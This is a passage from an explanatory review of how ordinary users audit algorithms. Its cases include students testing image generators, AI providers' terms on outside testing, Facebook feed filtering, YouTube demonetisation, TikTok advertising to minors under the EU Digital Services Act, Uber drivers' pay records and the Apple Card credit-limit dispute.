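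Forty-five students at a US university tried the site. The three-week study required 40 minutes of auditing in class, and commenting on reports afterwards was optional. The students filed 164 reports, and 17 students wrote a total of 62 comments. About three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student, who came from Pakistan, saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until the site showed them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Another reported that the generator drew huge houses for white Americans and small ones for African Americans.

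The students' coverage was narrow, with race and gender making up 69% of the 205 labels they attached for affected groups, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Nobody filed a report labelled with both age and income, or both disability and education. Students who opened more worked examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but those who opened many often submitted close variations on them. The study had no comparison group working without the site, so it cannot show how many of the faults the students would have found anyway.

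Many of the reports would also need further testing before they could count as evidence of a pattern. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. If two sets of six pictures are compared, the number showing a given feature must differ by at least five to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a split of five to one could still be due to chance. The students also tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, five comparisons have a 23% chance of producing at least one, even when no real difference exists. Further testing matters less where a single picture is offensive in itself. The students had an easier task than most users would, because they all tested one known version of an open model that keeps no memory of its users.

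Ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, then reviewed the reports. All found them useful for understanding harms, and several wanted side-by-side comparison in their own companies' tools. One valued comments that expressed surprise, because they indicated which faults would provoke a public reaction if someone posted them on Twitter. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a wish to avoid bad publicity more than a commitment to the people harmed. The practitioners did not work on the system covered in the reports, so none of them had to decide whether to fix anything.

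### Giving part of the work to AI

If testing takes many attempts, software could make some of them. Park and colleagues gave user auditors three AI agents, which are programs that carry out parts of a task. One suggests messages to send, another reads the finished conversation and flags possible failures, and the third drafts the report. The auditor can edit or reject anything the agents produce. Seventy-one students, most of whom had never done such testing, spent 12 minutes looking for failures in the shopping assistant with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started with the agents, and the rest started without them. A student's success rate is the share of their messages that led to what the student judged to be a failure.

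| Measure | Without AI agents | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Approaches tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Exchanges rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate more than tripled with the agents' help, but half the students found nothing with or without it. More students tried each kind of approach when they had the agents, but the class as a whole covered no new kinds, since the students had between them tried every kind without help.

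It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better tests and how much from a different idea of what counts as a failure. The students judged success themselves, and in one condition they did so after reading an agent's opinion. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, and when the agent flagged a failure, their label for its type matched the agent's 96% of the time. Messages the students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9% against 4.4%), perhaps because the students had learned from the suggestions or because they had become readier to see a failure. But they did not accept all of the agent's judgments, since it flagged 275 of 310 exchanges and they counted only 51 as successes. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations again without knowing which condition each came from, which would settle the question.

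One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it" when the AI did the prompting. That is a serious drawback if users are involved because they notice things experts and software miss. Four practitioners who saw the results worried that the auditing agents would become outdated or repetitive and would need testing too. They also wanted to rerun a successful test after a fix, which requires a record of the whole conversation and the versions involved.

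### Collecting ordinary conversations

Students who have 12 minutes to find failures behave differently from people who want help with their homework. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from everyday use. Its browser extension, also called MonitrLLM, lets ChatGPT users submit a link to a conversation, along with its purpose, how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Users can later view and delete their submissions. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students sent 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194.

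Students gave the conversations an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet reported that 45 conversations, or 23%, failed in some respect. One student rated a conversation 4 while noting that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. Neither the transcript nor the rating alone would have revealed the problem. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question. Ojewale and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long conversations reflect difficulty more than interest. Another possible explanation is that harder tasks both need more questions and fail more often.

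The failure rate covers only conversations that students thought worth reporting, and the researchers suggest adding a random sample to measure how much this skews the rate. MonitrLLM also does not compare groups. To show that ChatGPT serves some students worse than others, it would need many more participants, and they would have to provide information about themselves. It is closer to the standing channel for reports that Dai and colleagues proposed. The submission form does not ask about the user's plan or memory settings, which a later auditor would need to reproduce a failure.

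### Recognising a fault

All these methods rely on the tester recognizing a fault on sight. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in Hawaii, where public schools must teach Hawaiian culture and language and many teachers come from the mainland. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu. They showed the educators real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including an account of Captain James Cook that left out the diseases his crew brought and his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief.

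The educators described five kinds of cultural misrepresentation: plain errors, superficial references, a Western point of view, too little of Hawaii's ethnic diversity, and depicting Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. But they did not all recognise the same examples. Most participants found a maths puzzle for Honolulu pupils about picking pineapples offensive because of pineapple plantations' part in colonisation, while some saw no bias in it. When the researchers showed a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, one group had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another group rejected the picture at once and expected newcomers to use it "without thinking twice".

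A larger sample does not help testers who cannot see a fault, and a majority vote can overrule testers who can. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to check the WeAudit reports. On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found a picture harmful. In a few cases, however, most checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose groups had few members among the checkers.

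The educators wanted tools that would warn about problematic outputs, let pupils add their own warnings, and show whose perspectives an answer includes and omits. They also wanted to trace the "genealogy" of a source, meaning who wrote it and who taught the author. Hawaiian stories differ from one teller to another, so there may be no single correct version to check an answer against, and teachers decide whether to trust a story by its lineage. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design in which less experienced users pass doubtful outputs to people with more cultural knowledge, but they did not build a working tool. The educators disagreed about who should run such a tool. Some preferred the state's education officials, some wanted no government involvement, and others wanted each school to decide.

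### Permission to test

Users can ask a chatbot for pictures of doctors, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of scripts to collect hundreds of outputs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic prohibits automated access to its consumer service except with its explicit permission or through its API, which lets other programs connect to its models under separate commercial terms. A user who wants 580 outputs must therefore type 580 prompts or use the API, which may lack the memory and hidden instructions of the app that people use.

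The rules are a greater obstacle for users who want to know whether a chatbot's safeguards protect everyone equally, for example whether it will insult one religion more readily than another. To prove such a fault, users have to produce the output that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to bypass their protective measures, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for attempts to do so. Users whose accounts are suspended can no longer repeat the test. OpenAI may suspend an account for a breach of its terms, or if the use could cause risk or harm to the company or anyone else, though the user can appeal. Anthropic usually tries to give notice before a suspension but may act without it, according to the wording in ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026).

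Anthropic's terms also forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Taken literally, this could cover any successful audit, since publishing evidence of bias damages the company's reputation. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the terms of five providers, including these three, and finds that they vary substantially in how strict and specific they are. A user may have to guess whether a test is allowed.

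The companies have reasons for their restrictions. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is to prevent the company's products from contributing to real-world harm, and Anthropic cited rapid advances in what AI agents can do when it tightened the policy's wording in 2025. A dangerous request looks the same whether it comes from a tester or from someone who means to use the answer, so exempting everyone who claims to be testing would leave a company with little protection. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid using their services to develop competing models, and a limit on bulk collection helps enforce that ban. None of these reasons justifies forbidding a test merely because the result would embarrass the company.

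Companies allow outside testing by organisations they work with. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR. An individual user, such as a schoolteacher in Hawaii, has no such arrangement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them, for example under computer-access law. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, and the paper suggests that independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Deng and colleagues want policymakers to extend such protection to end users.

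A follow-up proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows from how security researchers report software bugs. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about much more than security and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing each report to every affected developer, since a flaw in one company's model often occurs in others.

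OpenAI's terms for individual users contain neither of the two promises, and Anthropic's list of prohibited uses has no general exemption for good-faith testing. Google goes a little further. Under a clause quoted by the technology site 9to5Google, it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. But Google decides when the exception applies, so users may not find out whether their test qualifies until they have run it.

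## Social media feeds and Uber pay: each person sees only their own results

Facebook users and Uber drivers see an algorithm's output every day, for free and without asking permission, but each person sees only their own results. When Tony Arcieri posted his test of Twitter's image cropping, strangers could check it because everyone who uploaded his picture of Obama and McConnell got the same crop. Two people who open Facebook at the same moment get different posts, mostly for harmless reasons, since they have different friends and have clicked on different things. A woman who suspects that Facebook is hiding her posts, or a driver who suspects that Uber pays him less than others for the same trip, has no one else's results to compare with their own.

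Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, call the result an "experience cocoon". Each person's cocoon differs from everyone else's by an unknown amount, and usually nobody else sees it. They contrast this with the evening television news and the newspaper's front page, which people knew their neighbours were seeing too. Users can recover some of that knowledge by pooling their results, if they suspect something and the company cannot stop them from recording what they see.

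### Facebook's missing posts

In the early 2010s, many Facebook users did not know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, in a study that Social Science Space dates to April to November 2013. They asked whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in the participant's feed, and whether participants ever missed posts they would have liked to see. Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, were unaware of the filtering and thought they missed posts only because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers chose participants to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and social class, but even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points.

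Most of the 15 participants who knew about the filtering had found out by making comparisons. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and a few had checked a friend's page against their own feed. Seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Participants with more friends or longer memberships were not noticeably more likely to know, so people did not learn about the algorithm merely by being exposed to it.

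The researchers then showed all the participants what their feeds had left out. Their application, FeedVis, used Facebook's interface for outside programs to collect every post by a participant's friends over up to a week. It listed all the posts in one column and those that had reached the feed in another. A second view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. Some participants had taken a friend's silence personally, or assumed that the friend had left Facebook, when Facebook had filtered out the friend's posts. When allowed to rearrange the results, participants on average moved 43% of their friends but only 17% of the posts to a different category. More than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, because many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges among their friends that were not relevant to them.

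Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% of them had changed their behaviour, but also that nine reported no change in how they used Facebook, which would make the figure 70%. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, most often to sort posts by time. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by "liking" posts more selectively because they now expected it to affect what they saw. One had left Facebook. The study had no comparison group, and the people most affected may have been the most likely to reply.

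This is early evidence about one site, and awareness has probably risen since. Even at the time, the evidence was mixed. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020) cites an online survey by Rader and colleagues in which over 60% of respondents thought that the feed made them miss friends' posts. The Facebook users in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) described unfollowing pages, visiting friends' pages directly and searching online for explanations of the algorithm, and many wanted a chronological feed. That paper collected complaints, so it cannot measure how many people remained unaware. TikTok opens by default on a feed that its recommendation software selects, so users would be unlikely to miss that something is choosing the videos, but they still cannot see anyone else's feed.

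### YouTube creators test their titles

YouTube creators are better placed than viewers to audit the platform's algorithms, because they can upload a video and get a definite result. YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators who qualify, and its software can demonetise a video by removing or limiting the advertisements. From about September 2016, creators told one another that this was happening to videos on LGBTQ subjects that complied with YouTube's rules, and some sued. But a creator with one demonetised video could not tell whether the title, the content or an error was responsible.

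Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, describe how three creators tested in 2019 whether LGBTQ terms in video titles affected monetisation on YouTube. They took 100 videos from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", checked that they followed YouTube's rules, and uploaded them with the original titles. YouTube demonetised 33. When the creators uploaded the videos again with words such as "friend" or "happy" in place of the LGBTQ terms, none of those 33 lost its advertisements.

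This is a paired test, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If YouTube had demonetised a third of all uploads at random, the probability that all 33 videos would avoid demonetisation the second time is 0.67 to the power of 33, or about one in 550,000. A weakness of the test is that the changed titles always came second. A third round with the original titles restored would have shown whether YouTube treats a repeated upload more leniently whatever its title. Kingsley and colleagues did not repeat the test or verify the results. The creators published their working and coordinated through a public spreadsheet. Through further tests of individual words, they compiled a list of about 900 that triggered demonetisation. They suggested, but did not test, that the software had come to associate LGBTQ terms with videos about attacks such as the Pulse nightclub shooting.

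Because the test used separate uploads, creators did not have to risk losing income from their real videos. A video tends to get most of its views in the first day or two, so a creator who appeals successfully may already have lost most of the money. The test could not show how much income LGBTQ creators had lost overall, or how often YouTube's software made the same mistake with other subjects. The creators Kingsley and colleagues interviewed wanted statistics on demonetisation and its error rate, which only YouTube could supply.

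### Browser extensions and Facebook's objections

Users can record what a site shows them. A browser extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser, can do this automatically and send the results to researchers. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) used one to log the posts in Facebook feeds. The pages that a user "liked" affected which posts the feed showed, most of all in the top position. Even users with no declared preference got an uneven selection. Bodo and colleagues built a similar extension called Robin to observe personalised websites with their visitors' consent. Browser extensions do not work inside phone apps.

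Volunteers who install an extension can consent only for themselves, but their feeds also contain other people's posts. Facebook made this objection in two disputes in 2021. The first was with New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Its volunteers used an extension called Ad Observer to copy the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of this targeting information. In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the archive.

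Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appear on the ads. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

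The second dispute was with AlgorithmWatch in Berlin. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension to record their Instagram feeds, and in 2020 AlgorithmWatch reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch in May 2021 that the project broke its terms, which forbade automated collection. It said the project also broke European data-protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not consented. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It shut the project down in July, saying it could not risk a court case against a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

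Facebook's privacy argument has some merit. FeedVis had collected a week of posts from participants' friends, who were not taking part in the study, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app that only some of their friends had installed. The argument is much weaker against an extension that copies advertisements than against one that copies an Instagram feed, though a project that copies feeds can reduce the risk by deleting the pictures and names once it has counted what it needs. In both disputes, Facebook was judging the privacy risk of research into its own conduct.

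Platforms have also restricted official access to their data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023 and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later.

### Testing without permission

American researchers had long feared legal action as well as closed accounts. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* lists copyright claims, lawsuits for breach of a site's terms, and prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the legal risks of an uninvited audit. The Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed" the authorisation they have. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorisation, anyone who opened an account under a false name to test for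 discrimination would be committing a federal crime.

Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, two of the researchers behind FeedVis, were among those who sued the US government over this in 2016. By the time a federal court in Washington decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, the case concerned a plan by two other plaintiffs, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to create fictitious job-seekers and employers on recruitment sites. The judge held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Since that made the plan lawful, he dismissed the case without deciding whether a ban would have violated the researchers' right to free speech.

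The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The majority held that people exceed their authorisation only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. It did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can set those limits or whether contracts and policies can too.

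Together the two decisions make it unlikely that an American will face prosecution for testing a public website under a false name. A company can still sue the tester for breach of contract or ban them. Facebook closed the New York University accounts two months after *Van Buren*. A ban also harms an ordinary user more than a researcher with a spare account, since a driver or a creator may lose their livelihood.

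### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Researchers who cannot recruit volunteers can use simulated users, often called sock puppets. They can make two simulated users differ in only one respect, which is impossible with real users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used sock puppets to test whether TikTok was obeying the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 28 of the Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, the use of data about people to predict things such as their interests.

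The researchers created pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender, interest and apparent location in Germany. On the first day, each account searched for videos on its assigned interest, watched them to the end, and liked and saved them. For the next ten days, in December 2025, the two accounts in each pair used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day. A language model used each video's description to decide whether the account should watch or skip it. Afterwards, a second model used three frames from each video to label it as a formal advertisement (one that TikTok was paid to show), a disclosed commercial video, an undisclosed commercial video, or none of these. Two researchers checked 113 labels by hand and agreed with about 90% of them.

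The six accounts in the final analysis were shown 7,095 videos, 1,346 of them commercial. The next table combines the disclosed and undisclosed videos by creators and brands. "Matched" means the video was about the account's assigned interest.

| Account | Formal advertisements | Matched | Other commercial videos | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 21 | 5% | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 6 | 33% | 240 | 64% |
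| Fitness, aged 17 | 0 | n/a | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 301 | 19% | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, aged 16 | 7 | 43% | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, aged 21 | 208 | 24% | 93 | 88% |

Solarova and colleagues take a topic's share of the videos shown to one account and subtract its share among accounts of the same age with other interests, which corrects for topics that are common across TikTok. Gaming made up 41 of the 44 commercial videos by creators and brands that the 16-year-old gamer saw, and none of the 193 that the other two minors saw, so the difference was 93 percentage points. The researchers conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28 as written, but that minors still get highly personalised advertising. The Act counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not cover a brand's payment to an influencer.

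A 16-year-old who keeps seeing make-up videos cannot tell from their own feed that a gamer of the same age sees hardly any, or that an adult gets 300 formal advertisements while a minor gets none.

The evidence for the two conclusions is uneven, however. The finding that TikTok does not profile minors for formal advertisements rests on 28 advertisements, and the seven shown to the 16-year-old gamer matched the account's interests more closely than the baseline would predict. The finding about the other commercial videos is much clearer, but it may not show that anyone targeted the advertising. The accounts' activity had led TikTok to show them gaming or fitness videos, so most of their videos, commercial or not, were presumably on those topics. Comparing the commercial videos with the ordinary ones in the same feed would show whether the advertising was more closely matched. The effect on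 a child may be the same either way, though the remedy might differ.

The study also had only one account of each type, so its thousands of videos are repeated observations of six users. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds drifted towards AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which their software labelled poorly. A second gaming account's feed might also have drifted.

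Most users also lack the resources to use this method. It required powerful computers to analyse videos, internet connections that made the accounts appear to be in German households, and people to monitor the accounts continuously in case TikTok detected and banned them. Creating fake accounts can breach TikTok's terms, but Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act permits it for research into systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors.

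### Who can use Europe's data-access law

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. One covers data already public on the site, and the other covers the company's internal data.

A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator, which must approve both the person and the project before the platform has to hand anything over. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports the conditions that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS set out in a September 2026 keynote. Applicants must belong to an academic institution and be free of commercial interests, but they need not be based in the EU. They must study a systemic risk, show that they can't get the data elsewhere, meet formal security standards, and apply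 separately for each platform.

The process for requesting data opened on 28 October 2025. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team recounts applying for TikTok data that day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot for such requests. The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because the company has its European base in Ireland, rejected the team's request in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's status and independence from commercial interests. Brandstätter reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May and that none had obtained any data. Bruns reports that regulators had still not approved any requests by mid-September.

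The route to public data has fewer formalities and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities, so a group like AlgorithmWatch could qualify. But researchers must apply to the platform themselves. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the regulator cannot make the request for them. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year. Platforms and researchers also disagree about which data are public. This matters for personalised feeds because everyone may be able to see a post, but not that TikTok showed it to a particular 16-year-old.

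The European Commission has enforced this part of the law at least once. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X did this partly through terms that forbade researchers to collect the data automatically. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made such access too burdensome.

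Neither route is meant for ordinary users. Someone who wants to know why her posts no longer reach her friends is not studying a systemic risk, and she would have to meet requirements on funding and data security to ask. Users can read the explanations that platforms attach to recommendations, but these may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Article 40 helps drivers even less, since *Regulating pressing systemic risks* does not list Uber among the designated platforms.

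### How Uber drivers obtained their records

Drivers in the UK used a different law. They could once check Uber's cut themselves, because the company took a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%, and listed the fares in its weekly statements. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on place, time and other factors, some of which Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed the fares from drivers' statements. Some drivers asked passengers what they had paid, and one who had earned £32 for a trip learned that the passenger had paid £64. Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

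Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, recovered the fares through subject access requests, which let anyone in the UK or the EU legally demand the data an organisation holds about them. These requests cover existing records and are separate from the legal right to an explanation of a decision. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, filed the requests for drivers who had signed an authorisation. The study used responses for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

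Uber's reply for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers worked out what the fields meant from Uber's guidance, the weekly statements and the drivers. They removed names and scrambled the drivers' identity numbers before analysing the combined data. In a session with the researchers, fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. Their complaints included the growing time they spent waiting for work.

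### What changed after dynamic pricing

The researchers calculated hourly pay by adding up the payments to a driver in a week, subtracting Uber's charges and dividing by the hours worked. The result depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time logged in and available for work. Between 2020 and 2024 drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

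In the year after dynamic pricing began, inflation-adjusted pay was 3% lower than the year before by Uber's definition (£35.91 against £37.01) and 14% lower by the tribunal's (£19.06 against £22.20). Both definitions use the same payments, but only the tribunal's counts time spent waiting. Their ratio suggests that drivers spent about 40% of their logged-in time waiting before the change and about 47% after it. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

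Uber's cut was harder to compute. The records had no common identifier linking trips to payments, so Binns and colleagues matched them by time and then divided the driver's pay by the passenger's fare. They could not do this for the year from February 2022, because Uber had changed its systems and the fare field no longer showed what the passenger had paid.

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average cut was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to take a larger percentage of more expensive fares, so the average percentage understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

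This helps to explain how the average could stay the same while Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 and the later one March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues say the before-and-after pay figures are adjusted for inflation, but they do not say this about the revenue figures, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

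In response to earlier press reports of cuts as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The study's unchanged average gives his claim some support. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its cut, but still no figures for individual trips. Uber also calculates its share differently from the study, leaving out passenger discounts and third-party fees.

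Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these figures are not adjusted for inflation. Drivers who gained had accepted a somewhat higher share of the jobs Uber offered them, but the researchers found no difference in experience or hours that would explain who lost.

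The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is less secure. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, used them to predict pay in a later year, and scored the predictions with R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned about pay before dynamic pricing no longer helped them. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. If old patterns of pay had become useless, those models should have predicted poorly too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in 2022, so a fault in that year's data may partly explain the 2022 model's poor score.

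### What 258 volunteers can show

The study covered 258 of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. All of them had joined a campaigning organisation's scheme, perhaps because they were already unhappy with Uber. They were also younger than London's private-hire drivers overall (58% were under 40, compared with 32%), although a 2019 study co-written by an Uber employee put the figure for Uber drivers at 52%. The 1.5 million trips in the data do not make the sample more representative, because they all come from the same 258 drivers.

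How much volunteer bias matters depends on the claim. If drivers whose pay had fallen were more likely to volunteer, the finding that 93 of 114 drivers lost pay exaggerates the problem. It is much harder to see how volunteer bias could produce trips on which Uber kept half the fare, and a fairly small sample is enough to show that Uber's cut varies widely.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and drivers at the session blamed a recruitment drive for the longer waits. A comparison with similar drivers in cities that had not yet switched to dynamic pricing would help, but the system covered the whole country within months, and Uber did not announce when each region would switch.

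Subject access requests have a clear advantage over Article 40 because a driver needs no university post or approved research project. They also reach records that no extension could capture, such as a fare the app never displays. But each reply covers one person, and the company decides how to organise the data it sends. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before platforms responded, and somebody then had to store years of records of drivers' movements securely. Binns and colleagues advise researchers not to attempt this without a specialist partner.

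They also recommend laws that would make such requests less necessary, and point to Colorado, which has passed a law requiring ride-hailing companies to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. The law drew on FairFare, a project that pools American drivers' records to estimate Uber's cut.

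## The Apple Card: one real application per test

Many Apple Card applicants were married to someone whose results ought to match their own, whereas few Uber drivers or Facebook users know such a person. Apple launched the credit card in August 2019, and the bank Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and set each customer's credit limit. People applied on an iPhone and could start spending within minutes, and millions of Americans applied in the first few months.

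On 7 November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web-development software Ruby on Rails, complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where most of what a couple acquire during the marriage legally belongs to both. Li and colleagues recount that customer service staff told him it was "just the algorithm". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019) quotes him saying the couple had no separate accounts or assets.

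Goldman Sachs answered that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status when it assessed them, according to AppleInsider's *Five years later, the Apple Card is a huge but controversial success*. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before they could appeal. On 9 November, Linda Lacewell, head of New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, announced an investigation.

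### What a couple could find out

Nobody outside Goldman Sachs could run a paired test of the Apple Card, which would need two applications identical except for the applicant's sex. The bank did not ask applicants their sex, so a tester had no answer to change, and applying in the name of an invented person would be fraud. Real applicants could submit only their own finances, and each got a single result.

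Applying for an Apple Card was less risky than Li and colleagues suggest when they warn that it could affect a person's credit rating. A credit application often triggers a "hard inquiry", an entry in the applicant's credit record that can temporarily lower their score. But according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), an Apple Card application triggered one only after the applicant accepted an offer. A spouse could therefore apply, see the limit and decline the offer without affecting their score.

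A reporter for Fortune (2019) tried the experiment by asking her husband to apply. His limit was $7,500 and hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical and neither had any debt. Her result shows how little one couple can establish, and it does not refute Hansson's. Suppose 100,000 couples applied, and one couple in 1,000 got limits that differed tenfold, with husbands and wives equally likely to get the higher limit. Fifty wives would then have a tenth of their husband's limit. If those couples complained on Twitter and the other 50 kept quiet, an unbiased system would look badly biased.

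A proper survey of couples would remove that problem but leave another, because spouses who share a bank account often have different credit files. The department found that only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or that one might hold several credit cards while the other held one. Lenders treat a record of managing several debts as a sign of reliability, so the spouse with the longer record tends to get the better offer.

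A lender could give a higher limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and consider nothing else. Suppose that among 100 couples, 40 have a mortgage in the husband's name only and ten in the wife's name only. In the other 50, both spouses are on the mortgage or neither is, so their limits are equal. The husband has the higher limit in 40 of the 50 couples whose limits differ. That split is far too lopsided to be chance, even though the lender did not consider sex.

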